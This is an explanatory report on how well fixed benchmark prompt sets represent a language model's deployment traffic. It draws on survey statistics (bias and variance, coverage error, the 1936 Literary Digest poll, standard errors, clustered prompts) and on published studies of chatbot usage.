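# How well fixed sets of test prompts represent an AI model's behaviour in deployment

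## What a test score is meant to estimate, and the ways it can miss

Before releasing an AI model, developers run it on prompt sets, which are fixed lists of test inputs such as exam questions, programming tasks and requests the model should refuse. Each reply is then scored. A published prompt set is called a benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) observes that people often treat the scores as summaries of a model's capability and safety. The scores also influence which models organisations adopt and what researchers work on.

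After release, a model receives inputs that differ from the test prompts. Its deployment distribution consists of these inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can test a model on next year's requests, so evaluators use its score on a prompt set to estimate how it will perform on them. Pollsters face the same problem when they question a few thousand people to draw conclusions about millions. Survey statistics developed to address this problem, and its vocabulary applies to AI testing with few changes.

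### From 1,000 prompts to a claim about users

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly. A company that wants to use it for customer service concludes from the score that the model will serve users well 90% of the time.

That conclusion is about a target population, meaning all the units a claim covers. Here the units are the requests that the company's users will send. The company should specify the product and the period, because requests will differ between products and over time. The test's prompts came from another source, perhaps a collection of past exam papers. That source is the sampling frame, and any kind of request missing from it could not have entered the test. The 1,000 prompts are the sample. Statisticians call it a probability sample if every unit in the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection, but test developers often work less formally. *EvalSafetyGap*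 (2026) cites a review in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever is easily available.

Each prompt's result is then recorded as a tick or a cross. A tick means that the reply matched the answer key, not necessarily that a user got what they needed. The share of ticks, 90%, is the estimate. The quantity the company wants to know, called the estimand, is mean success over its users' requests.

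Researchers who apply the theory of psychological and educational testing to benchmarks discuss much of this as validity. In their terms, the company is relying on predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, says benchmark authors should justify every decision, from the definition of the phenomenon through the task and individual items to the final claim. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with a justification of why they validly measure something important. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) presents an account in which validity belongs to an inference rather than to the test, and that seems the right way to look at the 90%. One modest inference it formalises is that a model's expected error on a benchmark equals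 its observed error on that benchmark. The company's inference extends this to other inputs and to a different idea of success, and each extension needs its own support.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Write θ for the estimand and T for the estimate. Mosteller and Elashoff, in *Errors*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, define bias by way of a thought experiment. Imagine repeating the actual investigation many times and averaging the outcomes. For the 90% test, a repetition means taking another 1,000 prompts from the same frame and scoring them in the same way. The bias is the gap between the long-run average and the true value. The variance measures how widely the single outcomes scatter around their own average. With E for the average over repetitions:

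bias = E[T] − θ

variance = E[(T − E[T])²]

mean squared error = E[(T − θ)²]

The error of any one investigation splits into two parts, T − θ = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − θ). The first bracket is the sampling error of that particular draw and the second is the bias. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages out to zero, since the bias is a constant and the sampling error is zero on average. What is left is

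mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the model would serve 82% of the company's requests well, but would score 90% on average across repeated draws from the exam-paper frame. The bias is then 8 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts in each draw, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The mean squared error is about 64 + 1 = 65 squared points, nearly all of it from the bias. Its square root, a typical size for the error, is just over 8 points.

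An estimate with little bias can still lead to a bad decision. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, compared two simple models that predict house values in California, a linear regression and a decision tree. They estimated each model's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests the model on it. Over 50,000 repetitions, the estimates were almost exactly right on average: 4.00 against a true mean squared error of 4.02 for the regression, and 0.553 against 0.553 for the tree. Yet cross-validation ranked the two models in the wrong order in 75.3% of the repetitions. Low bias means only that estimates are close to the truth when averaged over many repetitions, and someone choosing between two models has the result of just one.

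### Sampling error and the errors that a full test would leave

Survey researchers call the difference between an estimate and the truth the total survey error. One part is sampling error, which arises by chance because the sample includes only some units from the frame, the list from which it is drawn. This part would disappear if the researchers questioned everyone on the list. The rest is non-sampling error, and two kinds of it matter most for prompt sets. Coverage error arises because the frame differs from the target population. Measurement error arises because the result recorded for a prompt differs from what the deployed system would have done.

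Suppose the company's exam-paper collection holds 50,000 questions and the company runs the model on all of them. The sampling error is now zero. The coverage error is as large as before, because users still send requests that resemble no exam question. The measurement error also remains, because running more questions does not correct an answer key that gives credit for replies that would not help a customer. In the formula, the full test removes the variance that came from drawing prompts but does not change the bias.

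Measurement error can include random variation as well as bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the survey researchers' scheme under the name Total Evaluation Error and applies it to 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and a further 16.7% came from judges differing on particular items. The wording of the prompts contributed less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore stabilise such a score more than adding items would. The analysis covers only the consistency of scores. Checking whether the judges are correct and whether the items cover the right content requires evidence from outside the test.

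A harder problem is whether a true value exists for the recorded result to miss. Mosteller and Elashoff's article describes American polls from before the country entered the Second World War. Within about six weeks, polls with differently worded questions about aid to Britain "even at the risk of war" found between 56% and 78% in favour, and there is no reason to treat any one of those figures as the true level of support. "Serves users well" is vague in the same way. The company could mean that the customer did not write again, or that an expert would approve the reply, and until it chooses, its measurement error is undefined.

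### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

The standard example of a huge sample that gave a wrong result is the 1936 presidential poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had called the previous five elections correctly. It mailed about 10 million postcard ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registrations, and nearly 2.4 million came back. History Matters' *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* reprints the magazine's final report, which described those totals as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They gave Franklin Roosevelt 42.9% of the two-party vote, but he received 62.5% in the election.

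The error was 19.6 percentage points. If those cards had been a simple random sample of voters, chance would rarely have moved the result by even a tenth of a point, so sampling error accounts for practically none of the error.

*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes more of the poll's error to nonresponse than to the sampling frame. Textbooks usually blame the frame, because people with telephones and cars were better off in the Depression and voted Republican. In May 1937 a Gallup poll asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Lusinchi reweighted the answers of the 764 recipients to fit the straw poll's known return rate and result. He estimated that 56.6% of the people on the mailing list supported Roosevelt. If every card had come back, the magazine would have named the right winner but still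 missed his share by 5.9 points because of coverage error. The other 13.7 points came from nonresponse, because Landon's supporters were much keener to return their cards.

These figures are rough. The Gallup poll used quotas instead of random sampling and relied on people's memory. In it, 64% of the recipients claimed to have returned a ballot, when the real rate was 24%. An earlier analysis of the same poll, by the political scientist Peverill Squire in 1988, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In both analyses, the list alone would not have produced a Landon victory.

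Something close to nonresponse happens when test developers discard candidate prompts because nobody can write a checkable answer for them. If the model does worse on these requests than on the others, the score comes out too high, just as the *Digest* poll was skewed by missing Roosevelt voters. For a prompt set, it is simplest to count this as coverage error, since the discarded requests never had a chance to affect the result.

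### Three quantities that one score has to serve

Binette and Reiter argue that evaluators too often compute a score without stating the estimand, the quantity the score is meant to estimate. Drawing on international guidelines for clinical trials, they recommend specifying four things: the metric, the population to which it applies, the way of acquiring the data (including how to handle gaps and inconsistent labels), and the rule for summarising the results. Changing any of these can change the estimand, even if the prompts stay the same.

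A single figure such as 90% could be an estimate of at least three different quantities. Let x be a possible request and w(x) its share of the deployment distribution.

The company wanted to know the released model's *mean success*. This estimand is the sum of w(x)·s(x) over all requests, where s(x) is the chance that the model handles request x well and w(x) is the request's weight in deployment. Because the estimand depends on these weights, the test prompts have to reflect deployment, or the evaluator has to know how they differ from it and correct for the difference.

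*Prevalence* is the share of deployment responses that show a given failure, such as an invented legal citation. It is the sum of w(x)·f(x) over all requests x, where w(x) is the share of deployment requests that are x and f(x) is the chance of the failure on x. Because this is a weighted average, estimating it also requires a representative set of prompts. Suppose testers write 1,000 prompts to provoke a failure and the model fails on 50 of them, a rate of 5%. If similar requests make up one in a thousand of what users send, and the model fails on them at the same rate and never fails on anything else, the prevalence is 0.005%, or one response in 20,000.

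*Possibility* is the question of whether the model can produce a given output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. The evaluator wants to know whether any request a user could make raises the output's probability above some small threshold. (A threshold is needed because a model that picks its words by chance gives almost any text a tiny probability.) The weight given to each request no longer matters, because the summary, in Binette and Reiter's terms, is now a maximum instead of an average. A representative set is unnecessary for this and usually a poor tool, since most ordinary requests come nowhere near the output in question. The 50 failures in the last paragraph are enough to show that the output is possible, however odd the prompts that produced them. Showing that it isn't possible is much harder, because that takes a determined search over many kinds of input, and confidence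 in the result depends on how thorough the search was.

Confusing how often a model fails in ordinary use with whether it can be made to fail leads to mistakes in both directions. A clean record on 1,000 everyday requests is weak evidence that a model cannot produce something dangerous, and a failure that specialists found after a week of trying doesn't show how many users will encounter it.

### What "representative" means

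The meaning of "representative" has changed in statistics. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed what he called a representative method to the International Statistical Institute. According to Statistics Canada's *The First Controversy*, he wanted to study a part of the population chosen to reflect the whole in miniature. Statisticians then disagreed about whether to choose the part by matching it to the population on known characteristics or by drawing at random. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper shifted opinion towards random selection. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that Neyman also applied the word to the method of sampling rather than to the sample. He called a method representative if its confidence intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit set in advance, whatever the population looks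 like.

William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller later collected the uses of the word in four papers, three from 1979 and one from 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six meanings they found:

- a bare assertion that the data are good
- the absence of selective forces
- a miniature of the population
- typical or ideal cases
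- coverage, in the sense that every relevant kind of unit appears at least once
- a pointer to some sampling method that the author specifies later

Some datasets are still called representative without supporting evidence. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset, which describes questions taken from Wikipedia passages as representative of all possible time-sensitive information. For prompt sets, the more important conflict is between a miniature, which matches the proportions of real traffic, and coverage, which aims to include the full variety of cases. A 1,000-prompt miniature of a chatbot's traffic could easily contain no medical emergency. A set built for coverage would contain one, along with many other rare cases, in proportions not found in any real product's traffic. The miniature is suited to estimating average success and how common a behaviour is, while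 coverage is suited to finding out what a model can be made to do.

In a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) doubts that "representative" has a formal definition. He suggests that a sample is representative if one could usefully use it to represent the population, so the answer depends on the use. A commenter on the post would rather drop the word, because sampling theory describes procedures and cannot justify calling one particular sample representative. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) offers a more definite definition that still depends on the use. It defines representativeness as the degree to which a sample's properties of interest resemble those of the target population. This report applies that definition to prompt sets. From here on, a set is representative, for a given model and estimand, to the degree that the value computed over the set (with weights,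 if there are any) matches the value over the deployment requests.

By this definition, a set can be representative for estimating mean success but useless for estimating how often some failure occurs, and it can be representative for one model but not its successor. Nobody can confirm that a set is representative just by inspecting it. A developer can match the mix of topics and languages to past traffic, but the results on the set must also match the results on unseen requests, which the test was supposed to estimate. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, nevertheless argues for judging samples by their balance on relevant features, however the researcher obtained them, because truly random samples are so hard to get in social research. Test authors could make the same argument. Neyman objected that this kind of matching rests on assumptions about the population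 that are seldom true, or seldom known to be true. With prompts, the assumption would be that topic and language determine how hard a request is for the model. Random selection doesn't need that assumption, but its guarantees apply over many draws, and the company has a single set of 1,000 prompts.

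## Sampling error and what the error bar on a score covers

The company in the customer service example has a single score, 90% on 1,000 prompts, and cannot repeat the draw to see how much the score would vary. It can still estimate that variation from the mix of passes and failures within its one sample. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have over many repeated draws. Error bars on published scores normally extend one or two standard errors in each direction.

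### The standard error of a 90% score

Suppose the prompts are independent random draws from the frame, and the model would get a share p of the whole frame right. The result on one prompt is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. It therefore misses its mean by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent results add up, which means that the number of ticks on n prompts has variance n·p(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

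SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 90%, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the standard error is 0.3/√n. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions of the procedure, about 95% of such intervals should contain p.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval around 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1% to 95.9% |
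| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Because n is under a square root, a tenfold gain in precision costs a hundred times as many prompts.

The formula is old, but language model developers have been slow to use it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for language model tests and recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

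A standard error can show whether a difference between two scores needs explaining. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. For Claude Opus 4.1, the two scores were 74.9% and 73.2%. The standard error was 3.2 points, so chance could easily produce the 1.7-point gap.

### Small prompt sets

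The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked this by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They picked 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes.

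Part of the problem is that the formula uses the observed score in place of p. A lucky draw that pushes the score towards 100% also shrinks the error bar, and a perfect score gets no error bar. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from that p. For 90 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, noticeably lower than the interval in the table. With the same score on 1,000 prompts, the two intervals differ by less than 0.2 percentage points at either end.

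Small sets are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. Even a large benchmark may have few questions on any one subject a reader wants to examine. Arawjo simulated sets of fewer than 100 items and, like Bowyer and colleagues, warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the observed results. His software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He also found that the errors of automated judges need a separate correction.

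### Variation between prompts and between repeated answers

If the company ran the same 1,000 prompts again tomorrow, the score would probably move a little, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance. This is a different source of variation from the choice of prompts. Miller separates them by writing the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of the overall score is

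(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ²] is the variance between repeated answers to one question, averaged over the questions. Adding questions reduces the contribution of both terms to the score's variance, whereas adding answers per question reduces only the contribution of the second.

In Miller's worked example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With one answer to each of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 1.0, and more answers cannot reduce it below 0.9. An evaluator who treated all 10,000 answers as independent would report 0.5 points, half the correct figure.

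Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources data noise and prediction noise. Some evaluators run a fixed set several times and publish the spread between runs as their error bar. Wang points out that this spread measures only prediction noise. A model that always gave the same answers would show no spread, yet it would still get a different score on another set of questions.

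Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words) to remove prediction noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its true mean score is 67%. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half, and the mean rises to 75%. The answers are repeatable, but the score describes the model at a setting users may never encounter.

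### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose model A gets 900 of the 1,000 prompts right and model B gets 880. If the two had answered separate sets, the variances of their scores would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so a 2-point lead would not be surprising even if the models were equally accurate.

The two models answered the same prompts, however, and mostly succeeded on the same ones. Suppose both were right on 860, only A on 40, only B on 20, and neither on the remaining 80. A's score minus B's is then +1 on 40 prompts, −1 on 20 and zero on the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.77 points. The 95% interval for A's lead now runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero.

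The general formula is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the two models do worse on the same questions, as most pairs do. Subtracting it removes the variation that comes from drawing an easy or hard set of questions, which affects both scores. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Readers can therefore roughly check published comparisons without the answers to individual questions.

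Averaging over repeated answers makes a paired comparison more sensitive. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. The gap between two such models must be about 11 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 points in a paired one. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. It helps this much because pairing cancels most of the data noise, and most of the remaining noise is typically prediction noise.

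Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. Under assumptions that Miller describes as fictional but reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Many specialised benchmarks are much smaller.

### Prompts that share a source

The derivation adds variances, which is valid only if the prompts are independent. Reading tests often ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Each further question on that passage therefore adds less information than a question on a new one would. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each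 in ten languages, allowing for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error. For RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%.

Survey statisticians summarise the loss in a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. With m prompts from each source it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between results on two prompts from the same source. If ρ is 0, the grouping does no harm. If ρ is 1, a model gets every question on a passage right or every one wrong, and the real sample size is the number of passages. Suppose the company's 1,000 prompts came from 100 exam papers, ten from each, with a ρ of 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7 and the standard error 1.8 points, about what 270 unrelated prompts would give.

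Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how sampling error changes when test problems come from fewer templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and produces variants by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu had one small mathematics model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so it contained the correct score only 51% of the time for the 10-template sets.

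Miller's correction needs a fair number of sources to work, because it estimates the variation between sources from the sources in the sample. With 10 templates, a related method that resamples whole templates still had only 85% coverage instead of 95%. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results on other questions and widened the interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped sets.

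Drawing prompts from a few sources adds less sampling error when the sources resemble one another. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and differences between repositories account for about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation of the score only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

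### The population behind the error bar

All these formulas depend on the assumption that the prompts are drawn at random from a larger population. Miller explicitly asks the reader to imagine that the questions came at random from a "super-population", which he describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen".

Test authors rarely draw questions from any such population, so the most natural way to interpret the population is as all the questions the same people might have produced by the same methods. The error bar then indicates how much the score might have differed if they had produced another set. This is useful, especially for deciding whether one model's lead on a benchmark is real. But we can't tell from the 1,000 ticks and crosses whether the set behaves like a random draw, or where the imagined population ends.

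Some evaluations don't need to generalise to a larger population of questions. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance, where only performance on those exact questions matters. The score then has no data noise, only variation between repeated answers.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which requires evaluators to choose between these two readings. The report defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. A plain average of the scores can estimate either, but the two need different error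 bars.

In Miller's decomposition, if the questions are fixed, their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, and the variance of the score is only E[σ²]/(nK). The variance for generalized accuracy also includes Var(x)/n. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and ten answers to each, the standard error is 0.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.0 for generalized accuracy. As the number of answers per question grows, the standard error for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero, while that for generalized accuracy stays above 0.9 points.

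Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual set of exam questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the intervals for GPQA Diamond. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, because it counts variation between questions as sampling error even though the questions are fixed. The same calculation was valid for generalized accuracy, though running each question several times made it more precise. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which means that one model did better on those particular questions but the evidence is too weak to say that it would do better on others like them.

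For generalized accuracy the report proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to a sum of two numbers:

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + bᵢ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that language model j answers question i correctly, aⱼ is its capability, and bᵢ is how easy the question is. The regression treats the bᵢ as random draws from a bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. Averaging the predicted chance of success over that curve gives the generalized accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, this produced accuracies similar to the plain averages, with the narrowest intervals of the methods compared. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which evaluators can partly check against the results. Arawjo notes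 that Keller and colleagues considered only right-or-wrong scores and acknowledged that very small benchmarks limit such methods.

The regression also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task, but their performance varied more between questions. Additional testing on the table task should therefore favour new questions, while repeated answers to the same questions would help relatively more on the fallacy task.

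Generalized accuracy measures performance on a population of questions similar to those in the benchmark, but the customer service company needs to know performance on its deployment distribution. In the earlier example, the model would serve 82% of the company's requests well, which is far outside the interval of 88.1% to 91.9%. Regression on benchmark results alone cannot correct this difference, because the results contain no information about what users ask or how often.

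### How scores move under other weightings

A plain average gives every prompt the same weight. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft examined how much the results on four benchmarks would change under other weightings (*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, 2024). The benchmarks were ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (predicting how an event continues), CommonsenseQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). They used 1,005 to 1,221 prompts from each benchmark and 8 to 14 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

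They first tested whether performance is correlated across prompts. For each prompt, they listed which models had succeeded and measured how similar the lists were. Then they shuffled each model's results among the prompts, keeping its overall score the same, and measured again. The real lists had a different pattern of similarity from the shuffled ones on all the benchmarks, although the strength of the evidence varied with the measure. On HellaSwag, for instance, a test that focused on the most similar pairs found nothing unusual.

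The correlation shows that prompts are not interchangeable, so the choice of weights can matter. The prompts could still be random draws. If authors drew questions independently from a population of easy and hard ones, models would still tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, and shuffling would break up that pattern. Paired comparison relies on the same pattern.

In one of two kinds of reweighting they tried, Ailem and colleagues grouped prompts on which the models had similar patterns of results. They scored the models only on the most typical prompt of each group, or gave more weight to prompts nearer to or further from the typical one. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Part of this movement may be chance, because scoring on typical prompts alone uses far fewer prompts.

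In the other, they drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. Accuracy on the three question-answering benchmarks varied by up to 10 points and the summary scores by up to 3. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the draws, while the ranking on the news summaries hardly ever changed. Drawing random weights of this kind is also a standard way to estimate sampling error, called the Bayesian bootstrap. A model with 70% accuracy on 1,200 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 such draws should be roughly 12 points apart. The 10-point range therefore mostly reflects ordinary sampling error. A real application could move the score further, because it would raise or lower the weight of whole topics together.

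A test set matched to real traffic by topic could still have a different mix of difficulties. Prompts with similar wording tended to produce similar results only on the news summaries. On ANLI, wording did not explain which prompts the models failed together, but human annotators' explanations of the failures did, and some of these pointed to weak arithmetic.

The models in the Microsoft study are now several generations old. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied a related issue with newer systems on 22 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They estimated how far rankings would persist on new tasks and with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, rather than reweighting prompts. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects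 lasting differences, and a value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for models from 0.44 to 0.75. An error bar computed from the tasks in one benchmark, run with one scaffold, does not include the variation between benchmarks or between scaffolds.

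## Coverage error and the requests a test set leaves out

The error bar on the customer service company's score does not account for requests unlike any in the test set. Survey researchers call this kind of omission non-coverage. Lepkowski, in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, groups it with non-response as one of two ways a survey fails to observe part of its population.

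### The size of the bias

Let W be the share of deployment requests that are of a kind the prompt set omits. Write μ_C for the model's mean success on the kinds of request the set covers, and μ_O for its mean success on the kinds it omits. The mean over all requests is then

θ = (1 − W)μ_C + Wμ_O.

A set drawn only from the covered kinds estimates μ_C. Subtracting θ gives the coverage bias:

bias = μ_C − θ = W(μ_C − μ_O).

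The coverage error is the share of requests left out times the difference between the model's mean success rates on the covered and omitted requests. Suppose the test set covers the kinds of requests that make up 60% of a product's traffic, and the model's success rate is 0.90 on those and 0.65 on the other 40%. The true mean is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.80, but the expected score on the test set is 0.90. The formula gives the same gap, 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

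Because the two factors multiply, a frame with a small gap is fairly safe. Telephone pollsters relied on this for years. According to *More on the Extent of Undercoverage in RDD Telephone Surveys* (2010), researchers believed that their standard frame missed only about 5% of telephone households. Even a 20-point difference between those households and the rest would have biased a result by one point. As people gave up their landlines, W grew without any change in the sampling method, because the frame omitted every household that had only a cell phone.

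The test results contain no information about μ_O, which could take any value from 0 to 1. In the example, a score of 0.90 on the covered requests is therefore compatible with a true mean anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs evidence about the omitted requests or an assumption that relates them to the covered ones.

Often a set includes some requests of the weaker kind but too few. If they make up 10% of the prompts and 40% of the traffic, the expected score is 0.875 and the bias is 0.075. An evaluator who knows their true share of traffic can correct this by giving those prompts more weight, but reweighting can't help if the set contains none.

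### When coverage bias reverses a ranking

People who choose between models often accept that benchmark scores are too high and trust the ranking anyway. Their reasoning works only if the bias is about the same for every model. Here is the model from the example, as model A, beside a competitor:

| | Covered requests (60%) | Omitted requests (40%) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.800 |
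| Model B | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.816 |

Model A scores 2 points higher than model B on the prompt set but 1.6 points lower in deployment. The bias in the comparison is W, the share of deployment requests that the set omits, times the difference between the two models' drops in score from covered to omitted requests. A drops 25 points and B drops 16, so the bias is 0.40 × 9 = 3.6 points, enough to turn A's 2-point lead into a 1.6-point deficit. If both models had dropped 25 points, the comparison would have had no bias and A would have kept its lead.

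Which model is better overall depends on how much of the traffic the test set omits. A is ahead by 2 points on the covered requests and behind by 7 on the omitted ones, so B is the better choice once the omitted kind exceeds 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, of all requests. The paired comparison of these two scores, which put A's lead between 0.5 and 3.5 points, does not reflect this because the test set omits the same requests for both models.

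Models may also lose the same proportion of their scores instead of the same number of points, which shrinks the leads but preserves the order. The order can also survive if the better models lose less. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but those with the best original scores tended to lose the least, so leads widened and the ranking hardly changed. This result supports comparisons on one narrow task with a carefully copied sampling frame. It is weaker support for comparisons of language models, because their users send many kinds of request and developers may have trained for some kinds much more than others.

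### What people use chatbots for

Estimating W requires some knowledge of real traffic, and two large developers have published studies of theirs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance made up about 29% and the other two about 24% each, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. United Nations University reports elsewhere that only 4.2% of messages involved computer programming. OpenAI classifies about half of all messages as "Asking", where the user mostly wants advice or information and not a finished piece of work.

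The study also has a coverage gap. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* points out that it included the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the Enterprise, Business or Education ones, so a firm can't use these shares to determine what its employees would ask.

In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified what its Claude models produced for users of the chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures are not directly comparable with those for ChatGPT, because Anthropic counted conversations and the ChatGPT study counted messages, which gives long exchanges more weight in the ChatGPT shares. Even so, the coverage of a prompt set depends on the product.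 A set of programming tasks leaves out about 96% of what consumers sent to ChatGPT, but it may cover much of what developers ask a coding agent to do.

Traffic also changes with the calendar. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled prompts during one ordinary week in May would collect few tax questions, even though the model might be released in time for the next filing season.

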